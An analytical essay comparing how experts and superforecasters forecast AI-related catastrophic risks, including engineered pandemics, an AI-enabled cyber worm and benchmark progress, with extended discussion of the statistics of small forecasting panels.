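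Superforecasters are also known for starting from base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. Humanity has never gone extinct, and the world usually changes slowly, so the sceptics in the eight-week project began with a very low estimate. The concerned group used a different base rate. Many large mammals died out when humans spread to new continents, and the group compared AI to those humans.

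The concerned group also put more trust in arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this trust comes from the group's position, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to what has happened so far. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when a position requires them.

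A less flattering explanation from Karger and colleagues is that when a question will not be answered for decades, forecasters don't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong and can look for evidence that supports what they already believe. In the tournament, those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their near-term and long-term forecasts need not reflect bias, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans will make ordinary forecasts for the years before that.

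### Where the groups agree

People often summarize these studies as showing that experts and superforecasters agree about the near future and about concrete events but disagree about distant catastrophes. The evidence for the agreement is good. In the tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators. On the 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

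Pandemic forecasts can test the pattern because the tournament asked about the same event over three periods. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) lists the answers for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity. These answers appear below with other medians from these studies.

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
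| Engineered pandemic by 2030 | 1.22% | 0.25% | 4.9 |
| Engineered pandemic by 2050 | 8% | 1.5% | 5.3 |
| Engineered pandemic by 2100 | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| AI harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
| Release restriction by 2030 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

For engineered pandemics, the experts' median answer for 2030 is almost five times the superforecasters', while for 2100 it is less than three times. These answers imply a yearly risk between 2030 and 2050 of 0.35% for the experts and 0.06% for the superforecasters, but about 0.05% for both after 2050. If these medians are taken at face value, the groups disagree only about the years before 2050. That conclusion may be too strong, since the median answers for 2050 and 2100 can come from different people.

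The gap between the two groups is about 1 percentage point for 2030 and more than 6 for 2100, so part of the apparent agreement about the near future comes from the probabilities being small. Ratios mislead when probabilities are high, because if one group says 62%, the other cannot give twice as much.

Past experience of similar events seems to help the two groups agree more than a near deadline does. The AI harm event requires only 50 deaths, and a single transport accident could cause that many. Natural disease also has a long record. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the median forecast for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen was 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among biological-risk experts. This supports the idea that the groups differ mainly where there is no base rate.

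The support is weaker for smaller events. For a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity and isn't caused by a genetically engineered pathogen, the groups' answers imply a yearly risk between 2030 and 2050 of 0.21% for the experts and 0.06% for the superforecasters. Both groups could draw on the same history of pandemics, but the experts' figure was more than three times as high.

The laboratory trial fits the common summary less well, since it was both concrete and already under way. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked what share of beginners would complete three core tasks. For beginners with AI, the median superforecaster said 16% and the median virologist 40%. For those with only the internet, the medians were 8% and 30%. With 17 virologists, these figures are imprecise, but the two groups disagreed about as much, in relative terms, as they did over a $10 billion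 worm.

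## Which group has been more accurate so far

Neither group has been clearly more accurate. In the forecasts that researchers can now check, experts did better on AI progress, and superforecasters did better on climate technology and the laboratory trial. Both groups mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. None of these forecasts were about what attackers would do.

### The tournament's first 38 questions

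By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. Those 38 covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart. That gap is roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile and could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

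The groups did differ on AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what then happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
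| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On average, the experts gave the true outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still less than 25%. Treating these four as yes-or-no events gives average Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25.

However, all four surprises about AI happened because AI improved faster than almost anyone expected in 2022, so they are not four independent tests. Anyone who was more optimistic about AI would have done better on all four questions, even without understanding it better.

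The climate questions suggest that optimism partly explains why the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, but on climate technology this made them less accurate.

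Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, though the medians still did not beat the trend rule. That improvement is more than five times the largest gap between groups, so combining forecasts mattered much more than choosing the right group.

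### AI's test scores and its help to beginners

Most experts in the 2025 study of biological risk expected the AI abilities in question to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the superforecasters did not expect them before 2030 either (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*). One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, written with the help of 57 virologists (AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*). OpenAI's o3 did this by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI can probably also do well on long-form questions about creating biological threats, another of the abilities.

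In the laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete three core tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all three, against a median forecast of 27%. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% did, against a median forecast of 12%.

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, though Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. They also ranked respondents by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

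The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how often beginners would succeed. They expected 30% to succeed without AI and 40% with it, an increase of a third. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%, a doubling. AI made no measurable difference, so the virologists were closer, in relative terms, on how much it would help. A risk modeller would have got a better baseline from the superforecasters and a better uplift factor from the virologists.

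The trial was too small to measure AI's effect precisely. The 5.2% success rate represents only four people in a group of about 77. If AI had really raised the rate to 10%, a group of that size would still produce four or fewer successes about one time in ten. The result is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with the 40% that virologists expected.

AI matched top virologists on a written test in the same year that it gave beginners in a laboratory no measurable help. Respondents predicted that the test result would come later than it did, and they overestimated how much AI would help the beginners. Risk models need forecasts of both test performance and practical help, and a good record on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

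### Forecasts made in 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, but usually no more than five years. Their median forecast was that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 40% by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 40.7%.

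They did worse on Cybench, the hacking benchmark that SaferAI used in its first panel. The best score was 35% when they made their forecasts. They expected it to rise to 62%, but it reached 82%. Some had assumed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test, because these would bring more scrutiny. Others thought the exercises were hard and did not extrapolate from the trend in scores.

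Three-quarters of these respondents saw more than a 10% chance that AI surpassing humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction, and half expected such AI by 2030. That half predicted 2025 no more accurately than the rest.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) is a broader review that compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

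Expertise in AI did not always make forecasts accurate. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd himself had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

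In August 2025, Todd forecast as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers, who had no special status as forecasters, were almost exactly right about 2025. This suggests that following AI closely may matter more than being called an expert or a superforecaster, though FrontierMath is only one benchmark.

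Todd chose which forecasts to review and has long argued that AI could advance quickly, so his comparison is less systematic than the tournament's scoring. It also covers questions that most forecasters, including Todd, got right. They expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

### Claude Mythos and the worm survey's dates

Respondents to the first wave of the worm survey, in July and August 2025, also forecast when AI would reach Elite Exploit Uplift. Halstead and Righetti's summary gives median forecasts of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but the body of their report gives 2032 and 2030. At the time, AI models were good at finding software flaws but poor at writing exploits for them.

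Within a year, this had changed. In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. Several hundred attempts produced two working exploits, which worked only with some of the browser's usual protections switched off. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, produced working exploits for the same flaws 181 times. It also found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently patched flaws in the core of Windows.

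Halstead and Righetti did not think Mythos had met the condition, partly because there was no public version without strong safeguards. They also noted that none of its exploits met all four of their criteria for an elite exploit. And teams of experts with very large computing budgets had produced these results, whereas the condition requires a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to succeed. Even so, they now consider both groups' dates conservative.

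Since then, open-weight models have moved closer to the best public ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on a general index of AI ability in October. A recent version of Claude Fable, Anthropic's safeguarded public form of Mythos, scored 53. Moonshot promised to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. This makes the survey's assumption of open-weight release seem more plausible, although a general score does not show that a model can write elite exploits.

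If AI met the condition in 2026, the experts' median forecast would be five or six years too late and the superforecasters' three or four. The superforecasters would then be closer, whereas the experts were closer on the tournament's AI questions. One explanation is that the tournament's experts on those questions knew AI, while the worm survey's experts mainly knew cybersecurity. But at most eight experts answered, so a two-year difference may be due to chance.

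Someone would have to run the condition's three-month study to determine the date, and a better model would probably come out before they finished.

### Attackers and rare disasters

Someone who predicts AI progress well may still misjudge what attackers want. Whether North Korea would release a worm depends on money, politics and fear of retaliation, and none of the scored questions tested knowledge of these. AI Digest's respondents were very accurate on FrontierMath but much less accurate about how people would respond to AI. They expected AI companies to earn about half of what they actually earned, and their forecast for the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem was about three times the actual figure.

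The Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate respondents put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.18%, while the figure for all respondents was 0.3%. That difference is small compared with the spread of answers, the middle half of which covered a 200-fold range.

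Waiting for more results will not help much in judging which group is more accurate about rare attacks. The worm survey's baseline answers imply that the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm is about 12% according to experts and 5% according to superforecasters. A year without such a worm would therefore have a probability of 88% by the experts' estimate and 95% by the superforecasters', so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.08. If AI had stopped improving, so that these estimates applied every year, it would take about 30 such years in a row to favour the superforecasters by ten to one. A single such worm would favour the experts by 2.4 to one.

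### When the date is wrong

Even if the experts were five years late about Elite Exploit Uplift, their estimate of the risk it brings could still be right. That estimate is conditional, meaning that it applies only if AI reaches the ability. The overall chance of a $10 billion worm combines it with the timing forecast:

P(worm) = P(uplift) × P(worm if uplift) + P(no uplift) × P(worm if no uplift)

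The median expert's answers were 41% with uplift and about 12% without. If there is a 5% chance that AI has the ability in a given year, the total is 0.05 × 41% + 0.95 × 12%, or about 13%. If that chance is really 60%, the total is about 29%, though only the timing forecast has changed. An AI company deciding what to do once its model passes a test needs only the 41% estimate.

However, conditional forecasting is a separate skill. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) asks whether AI systems that forecast ordinary events well can also estimate how one event would change the chance of another, and the same question applies to human forecasters.

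A mistaken date can also be a sign that the conditional estimate is wrong. A respondent may have said 2032 because they believed that writing exploits takes rare skills that AI cannot easily supply. If so, they may also have underestimated how much a lone hacker could do with AI's help.

If the ability arrives early, defenders have less time to prepare, which raises the risk, but the AI may be worse at the other parts of an attack, which would lower it. Respondents who thought the ability was years away may also have pictured a more advanced AI, as in the biological-risk study.

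The worm survey's baseline is going out of date faster than its estimate for the uplift scenario. The threefold increase in risk is measured from the AI of 2025, which could rarely write a working exploit. Some of that increase may already have happened, so multiplying today's risk by three could count it twice. Defenders have changed too, because Anthropic gave Mythos first to organisations that use it to find and fix flaws. Answers about the willingness of states will probably go out of date more slowly, because they depend less on the latest AI model.

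Forecasts can become more accurate when the same people are asked again. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because they fell halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. After Todd corrected this at the end of 2025, the forecasts became more accurate. After Parry and colleagues told their respondents the trial's results, most lowered their forecasts for beginners with AI. The new median was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These new forecasts may be too low, because forecasters have often underestimated AI's progress.

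## What a panel of four, nine or thirteen people can show

Four cybersecurity experts and thirteen superforecasters answered the second wave of the worm survey, and SaferAI's ransomware panel had nine experts. Other people would have given different numbers. Statistical methods can estimate how much the numbers might have differed only if the respondents were drawn at random from a defined population, such as everyone who writes exploits for a living. GovAI and SaferAI asked people they could reach, so their panels were not random samples, and nobody has a list of all cybersecurity experts to sample from. The calculations below therefore describe the best case, and the real uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

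Most of them also concern the population's opinion, which may differ from the truth. Even if researchers asked every cybersecurity expert in the world and knew the median opinion exactly, that opinion could be wrong.

### An interval for the median

The simplest method, which Penn State's *For A Median* explains step by step, makes no assumption about how opinions are spread. Half the population lies below the population median and half above it, so each randomly chosen person is like a coin toss. The range from a panel's lowest answer to its highest misses the population median only if every toss comes out the same way. With *n* people, the chance that all are above it is (1/2)ⁿ, and the chance that all are below it is the same. The range therefore contains the median with probability

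1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

The widest possible interval has a confidence level of 87.5% with four people, 93.75% with five and 96.9% with six, so a panel needs at least six people to reach the usual 95%.

With a larger panel, a range that leaves out the highest and lowest answers can still be likely to contain the population median. Nine answers can fall above or below that median in 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. The range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest misses the median if at most one answer is below it (1 + 9 = 10 patterns) or at most one is above it (another 10), so it contains the median in 492 of the 512 patterns.

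| People | Interval | Chance of containing the population median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Lowest to highest | 87.5% |
| 5 | Lowest to highest | 93.8% |
| 6 | Lowest to highest | 96.9% |
| 9 | 2nd to 8th | 96.1% |
| 13 | 3rd to 11th | 97.8% |
| 46 | 16th to 31st | About 97% |

With thirteen people, the interval still covers nine of the thirteen answers, but it covers only about the middle third with 46, the number of experts in the 2025 study of biological risk.

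Analysts who want exactly 95% confidence can interpolate between neighbouring answers. According to *An Improved Method for Constructing Confidence Interval of Median*, the result then depends, usually only slightly, on how opinions are spread. Interpolation does not help a panel of four or five, because there are no answers beyond the lowest and highest to interpolate towards.

Murray and colleagues defend small panels in their Cybench pilot report by citing a 2005 paper on Delphi methods. The paper found that studies with fewer than ten people are rare, but that researchers can rely on a small sample if the field has few experts. The arithmetic supports this for very small fields. If only ten people understood a subject, the range of four randomly chosen answers would contain the median of all ten 95.2% of the time. With twenty such people the figure is 91%, and with thousands it is 87.5%.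 Cybersecurity has many thousands of experts, but far fewer may also know how AI can help an attacker.

An analyst can calculate a 95% interval from a panel of four if they assume a shape for the spread of opinion, usually a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is a factor of ten, so that about two-thirds of experts are within a factor of ten of the middle. The 95% interval for the middle then extends by a factor of 39 in either direction with four people, 6 with nine, 4 with thirteen, and 2 with 46. Opinion can be more spread out than this. When researchers asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range, which corresponds to a standard deviation of a factor of about 50.

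### When the median falls between two camps

The bell curve is a poor assumption when people split into camps. The four experts gave a median chance of 27% that a TA4 actor, such as North Korea, can develop an elite exploit within a year. But Halstead and Righetti report that some experts put it at 1–5% and several others at more than 50%, which probably means two experts in each camp.

The median of four answers is the average of the middle two. Answers of 1%, 2%, 52% and 70%, for example, have a median of 27%, which nobody gave and both camps would reject. A fifth expert would move the median to 5% or less if they agreed with the low camp, or to about 52% if they agreed with the high camp. If one of the original four had not replied, the median would have been 2% or 52%.

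When a panel is divided, the share of people in each camp is a better summary than the median, but four people are too few to estimate that share precisely either. If two of four randomly chosen experts hold a view, the 95% interval for its share of the population runs from 7% to 93%. If 23 of 46 hold it, the interval runs from about 35% to 65%.

The Cybench pilot had the same problem. After the researchers excluded two people for misreading the question, the final answers for the hardest exercise were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The median is 70%, but removing any one of the three higher answers would lower it to 54%, again between the two camps. The experts had discussed the exercise in two separate groups, so their answers were not independent. If they had been, the range from 38% to 75% would have had a 93.75% chance of containing the population median.

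### Comparing experts with superforecasters

Researchers usually treat a gap between two groups as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If each group's answers follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the true gap that such a test detects 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

standard deviations, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the 5% limit, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. For 4 experts and 13 superforecasters, the formula gives 1.6. The exact figure is about 1.7, because so few people also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For the 46 experts and 22 forecasters in the biological-risk study, it is about 0.7.

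If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, the worm survey's second wave could reliably detect only gaps of fortyfold or more, while the biological-risk study could detect gaps of about fivefold. Recruiting more superforecasters would hardly have helped the worm survey, because with only four experts it could reliably detect only gaps of 1.4 standard deviations or more, even with an unlimited number of superforecasters.

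The first wave, with 8 experts and 13 superforecasters, was somewhat better. The most striking gap between the two groups was 2.7-fold, on the chance of a $10 billion worm under Elite Exploit Uplift. Even if the standard deviation was only a factor of three, a survey of this size could reliably detect only a true gap of about fourfold or more.

Surveys of small groups also exaggerate the gaps they detect. If experts and superforecasters really differed by half a standard deviation, a survey with groups of 4 and 13 people would find a significant gap only about one time in seven. To be significant, the measured gap would have to be at least 1.2 standard deviations, more than twice the true size.

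Rank tests use only the order of the answers, so they don't assume a bell curve. But small groups can be ordered in only a few ways. *Nonparametric tests* gives the example of groups of six and four, which have 210 possible arrangements. Two groups of three have 20. In 2 of those 20, everyone in one group answers higher than everyone in the other, since either group could be the higher one. Chance alone would produce a split that complete 10% of the time, so groups of three can never reach the 5% standard. The pilot's groups of three and two have only ten arrangements, so they can't reach it either.

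A survey that would miss most gaps between two groups also cannot show that they agree. Halstead and Righetti write that the median expert and the median superforecaster disagreed relatively little about capability. For TA5 actors, such as the United States and Russia, the two medians for developing an elite exploit were 94% and 95%, and there is good independent evidence that these states can do it. For TA3, which includes well-known criminal groups, the medians were 1% and 25%. With only four experts, neither the agreement nor the disagreement is strong evidence about experts in general.

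### Losing half the experts between waves

Eight experts answered the first wave and four the second. A change in the median between the waves could therefore mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered.

Suppose the eight experts' answers to a question were 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with a median of 20%, and four of them later answer again with the same numbers. In 26 of the 70 possible groups of four, or more than a third, the median would at least halve or at least double even though nobody had changed their mind.

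That assumes people drop out at random. They may leave because they are busy, find the questions unanswerable, or do not think the risk is serious. The median of these eight rises from 20% to 50% if the four lowest drop out, and falls to 3.5% if the four highest do.

How far dropout can shift a panel's median depends on the share of people who leave. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. Whatever the other 58 would have answered, the full panel's median would lie between about the 36th and 64th percentiles of the remaining answers. It would be at the 64th if all 58 would have given higher answers than anyone who stayed, and at the 36th if all 58 would have given lower ones.

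When half the panel leaves, there are no such limits. If the four missing experts would all have given higher answers than the four who stayed, the median of all eight would be halfway between the highest remaining answer and the lowest missing one, and that missing answer could be anything up to 100%.

The usual remedy is to compare each person's second answer with their first. In the worm survey, this would show whether the four people who stayed had changed their answers, but not why, because the researchers had also lengthened the period from three months to twelve.

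### How one parameter changes the total

A wrong estimate matters only as much as the total depends on it. In the worm model, each class's yearly chance of an attack is its chance of developing the exploit, times its chance of building the rest of the worm, times its willingness. The experts' baseline medians give:

- **TA3:** 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03%
- **TA4:** 0.27 × 0.55 × 0.57 = 8.5%
- **TA5:** 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.35 = 32.2%

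TA1 and TA2, the lone hackers, add nothing to the risk because the experts' median estimates of their ability were 0%. The chance of at least one attack in a year is therefore 1 − (0.9997 × 0.915 × 0.678), or 38%.

Most of this comes from the estimated 35% chance that at least one of the most capable states would be willing to release a worm. The superforecasters' median for the same parameter was 5%. Using 5% instead lowers the TA5 term to 4.6% and the total to 13%. Expected damage also falls by two-thirds, however much damage one attack is assumed to cause.

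A single person could have made this difference. Suppose the four experts answered 3%, 5%, 65% and 80%, giving a median of 35%. If someone who thought 5% had replaced the expert who said 65%, the median would have been 5%. These numbers are invented, but Halstead and Righetti report that for every class, answers about willingness ranged from close to 0% to more than 60%.

Which camp is right about TA4's ability affects the total much less. Changing the probability of developing the exploit from 27% to 2% gives a total of 33%, and changing it to 52% gives 43%.

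TA5 willingness also affects how much risk AI appears to add. Suppose AI gives lone hackers a 20% yearly chance of carrying out an attack and changes nothing else. The model counts only the first attack, so these hackers add to the total risk only in years when nobody else attacks. They add 12.4 percentage points if TA5 willingness is 35%, and 17.5 points if it is 5%. An expert who is more worried about states will therefore give a lower estimate of the risk AI adds than an expert who is less worried about states, even if both hold the same view of AI.

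Multiplying medians can also produce a total that nobody on the panel believes. Suppose four experts give these answers about one class of attacker:

| Expert | Capability | Willingness | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| D | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 4.75% |

All four think the chance of an attack is about 5%, but multiplying the two medians gives 9%. Each median depends on the two people in the middle, who may be different for each parameter. SaferAI avoids this problem by drawing all the parameters from one expert at a time. Readers of the worm report could check how much the problem matters there if the researchers published each respondent's own total.

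### Why more people do not always help

The calculations so far cover how well a panel represents a population of experts. The accuracy of the panel's average also depends on whether the panelists make the same mistakes.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that people who decide independently still tend to rely on similar information or process it in similar ways, and that social influence can make their errors even more alike. The worm survey's respondents all read the same briefing, and nearly all public information about large modern worms comes from WannaCry and NotPetya. If those two attacks are misleading, most experts will err in the same direction.

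Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part of their own. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the shared part's fraction of the total variance, which is also the correlation between any two people's errors. Averaging *n* people shrinks only their own part, so what remains of one person's variance is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

The effective sample size is the number of people with independent errors who would do equally well. It is one divided by this quantity:

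*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, credit the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

| People | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 13 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 46 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

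If the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.3, four experts are as informative as 2.1 independent ones and 46 are as informative as 3.2, so recruiting another 42 adds the equivalent of about one independent expert. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes correlation as a penalty that stays constant as the number of experts grows. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) points out that experts with identical errors are no more accurate than a single expert, however many there are.

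Nobody knows ρ for cybersecurity experts judging rare attacks. To measure it, researchers would need many similar questions with known answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič could do this for language models because they used estimation questions whose answers they could look up. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models. Two answers from the same model typically had a correlation of 0.91, which makes thirty such answers equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Answers from two different models typically had a correlation of 0.59, and thirty answers with that correlation are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. People probably differ from one another more than copies of one model do, but there is no comparable figure for them.

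Shared error also doesn't show in the answers to a single question. If everyone overestimates a risk threefold, their answers will be as close together as if everyone were right. Discussion can make this problem worse. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had the models debate in groups, the spread within each group fell by 93%, but the error the models shared hardly changed. The growing agreement within the Cybench pilot's groups is similarly weak evidence that they were right.

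Averaging cancels systematic errors only if different people have different ones, so Halstead and Righetti are too optimistic when they write that it improves accuracy because "both systematic and random errors tend to cancel out across individuals". One paper they cite, *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), calls a crowd wise if its combined judgment has a smaller expected squared error than that of a randomly chosen member. This is a low standard, because a panel whose members overestimate a risk by factors of two to five can easily meet it and still be wrong by a factor of three.

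Adding people who make different mistakes improves a panel's average more than adding people who make the same ones. Suppose everyone is equally accurate, and the correlation between two people's errors is 0.3 within each group but only 0.1 between an expert and a superforecaster. The average of four experts and four superforecasters is then as accurate as the average of 3.5 independent people, and more accurate than the average of 46 experts. This is a good reason to include both groups, as the worm survey did, even if neither is more accurate than the other. It also suggests averaging the two groups' answers as well as reporting them side by side.

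If recruitment is biased, a larger panel can be more likely to misrepresent expert opinion. Suppose 30% of experts think states are likely to release worms and 70% think they are not, but the first group is keener to take part and makes up 60% of volunteers. The first group then has a 68% chance of being the majority on a panel of five and a 91% chance on a panel of 45. If it is the majority, the panel's median will be on the opposite side from most experts. The larger panel would also have a narrower interval, so readers would trust it more.

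### Each expert's own uncertainty

A respondent who answers 30% may think the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Adding respondents does not reduce this uncertainty, which is separate from sampling error, the chance that another panel would have answered differently. If a thousand randomly chosen experts all answered "about 30%, but it could be anywhere from 10% to 60%", researchers would know the median opinion almost exactly but would still know little about the risk.

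SaferAI's ransomware simulation includes each expert's own range and the disagreement among the nine, but not the possibility that another nine would have disagreed differently. The worm report's 90% ranges leave out the same uncertainty. They come from a Monte Carlo simulation of the parameter estimates, but Halstead and Righetti call them confidence intervals, a term many readers will associate with sampling error. The choice of people affects the worm estimate far more than the choice of curve. When Halstead and Righetti tested two kinds of curve for the capability and willingness estimates, median damage typically changed by less than 20%, while replacing one of the experts' medians with the superforecasters' changes the total by two-thirds.

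A method called the bootstrap gives a rough idea of the missing part. A computer draws nine experts at random from the panel of nine, allowing repeats, and reruns the simulation with them. It does this thousands of times. Any one expert is absent from about 35% of these artificial panels and appears at least twice in about 26%.

Suppose eight experts think AI will double the damage and the ninth thinks it will multiply it by 50. The mean is a 7.3-fold increase. In the artificial panels that leave out the ninth expert, the mean is twofold, and in those that include that expert twice, it is almost thirteenfold. A reader who saw this range would know that the 7.3 depends on one person. In Murray and colleagues' simulation, more than three-quarters of the results were below the mean, so a test like this would be worth running. The bootstrap only resamples opinions that panel members gave, so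 with nine people it will usually understate the uncertainty.

### Two worms are also a small sample

The historical record of large worms is as thin a basis for an estimate as four opinions. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms that cost at least $1 billion in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, and they put the yearly chance of one at about 13%. If such attacks occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.014 to 0.42 attacks a year, or from one attack about every 70 years to one about every two and a half. At the lower rate, the chance of two or more attacks in 17 years would be only 2.5%, as would the chance of two or fewer at the higher rate.

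Even this range is too narrow. WannaCry and NotPetya came within months of each other and used exploits from the same leak, so they were not independent. Counting them as one event gives a range of 0.0015 to 0.33 a year. The starting date also matters, because it falls just after a run of worms. Counting from 1998 to 2023 adds two data-damaging worms, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, and gives 0.04 to 0.39 a year, though most computers had much weaker defences when those two spread.

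The record can still rule out some answers. A rate of 0.42 attacks a year means a 35% chance of at least one attack in any given year. The experts' medians give 38%, slightly above this. The superforecasters' medians give 26%, and combining their 5% for TA5 willingness with the experts' other answers gives 13%. Both are within the range.

Halstead and Righetti read too much into the record in one place. To estimate whether a TA4 actor would release a worm, they assume that North Korea was able to do so from 1998 to 2009 and observe that it did not. They conclude that this "implies an upper bound risk per year of 8%", which is one divided by twelve. But if the yearly chance were 8%, twelve quiet years in a row would still have a probability of 37%. The 95% upper bound is the yearly chance *p* at which twelve quiet years would have a probability of only 5%:

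(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%

If North Korea had the ability for only the last six of those years, the bound rises to 39%. Halstead and Righetti estimate TA4 willingness at 2–5%. The twelve quiet years support that estimate much less than Halstead and Righetti suggest, though they also give other reasons for a low figure, such as North Korea's greater success with targeted theft, and say they have low confidence in it.

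They make the same mistake with the most capable states. No TA5 actor released a worm meant to cause broad destruction between 1998 and 2023, and they say this suggests a risk of at most 4% a year. But the 95% upper bound after 26 years without such a release is 11% a year.

TA5 actors did release one worm aimed at a narrower target, NotPetya. One such year in 26 gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to 20% for the annual probability. This check is useful because the parameter matters most to the experts' total. The experts' estimate of 35% is well above the interval, while the superforecasters' 5% is inside it. An estimate so far above the historical rate needs a good reason, and the experts may have had one, such as the greater risk of war between major powers since 2022.

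### What small panels are good for

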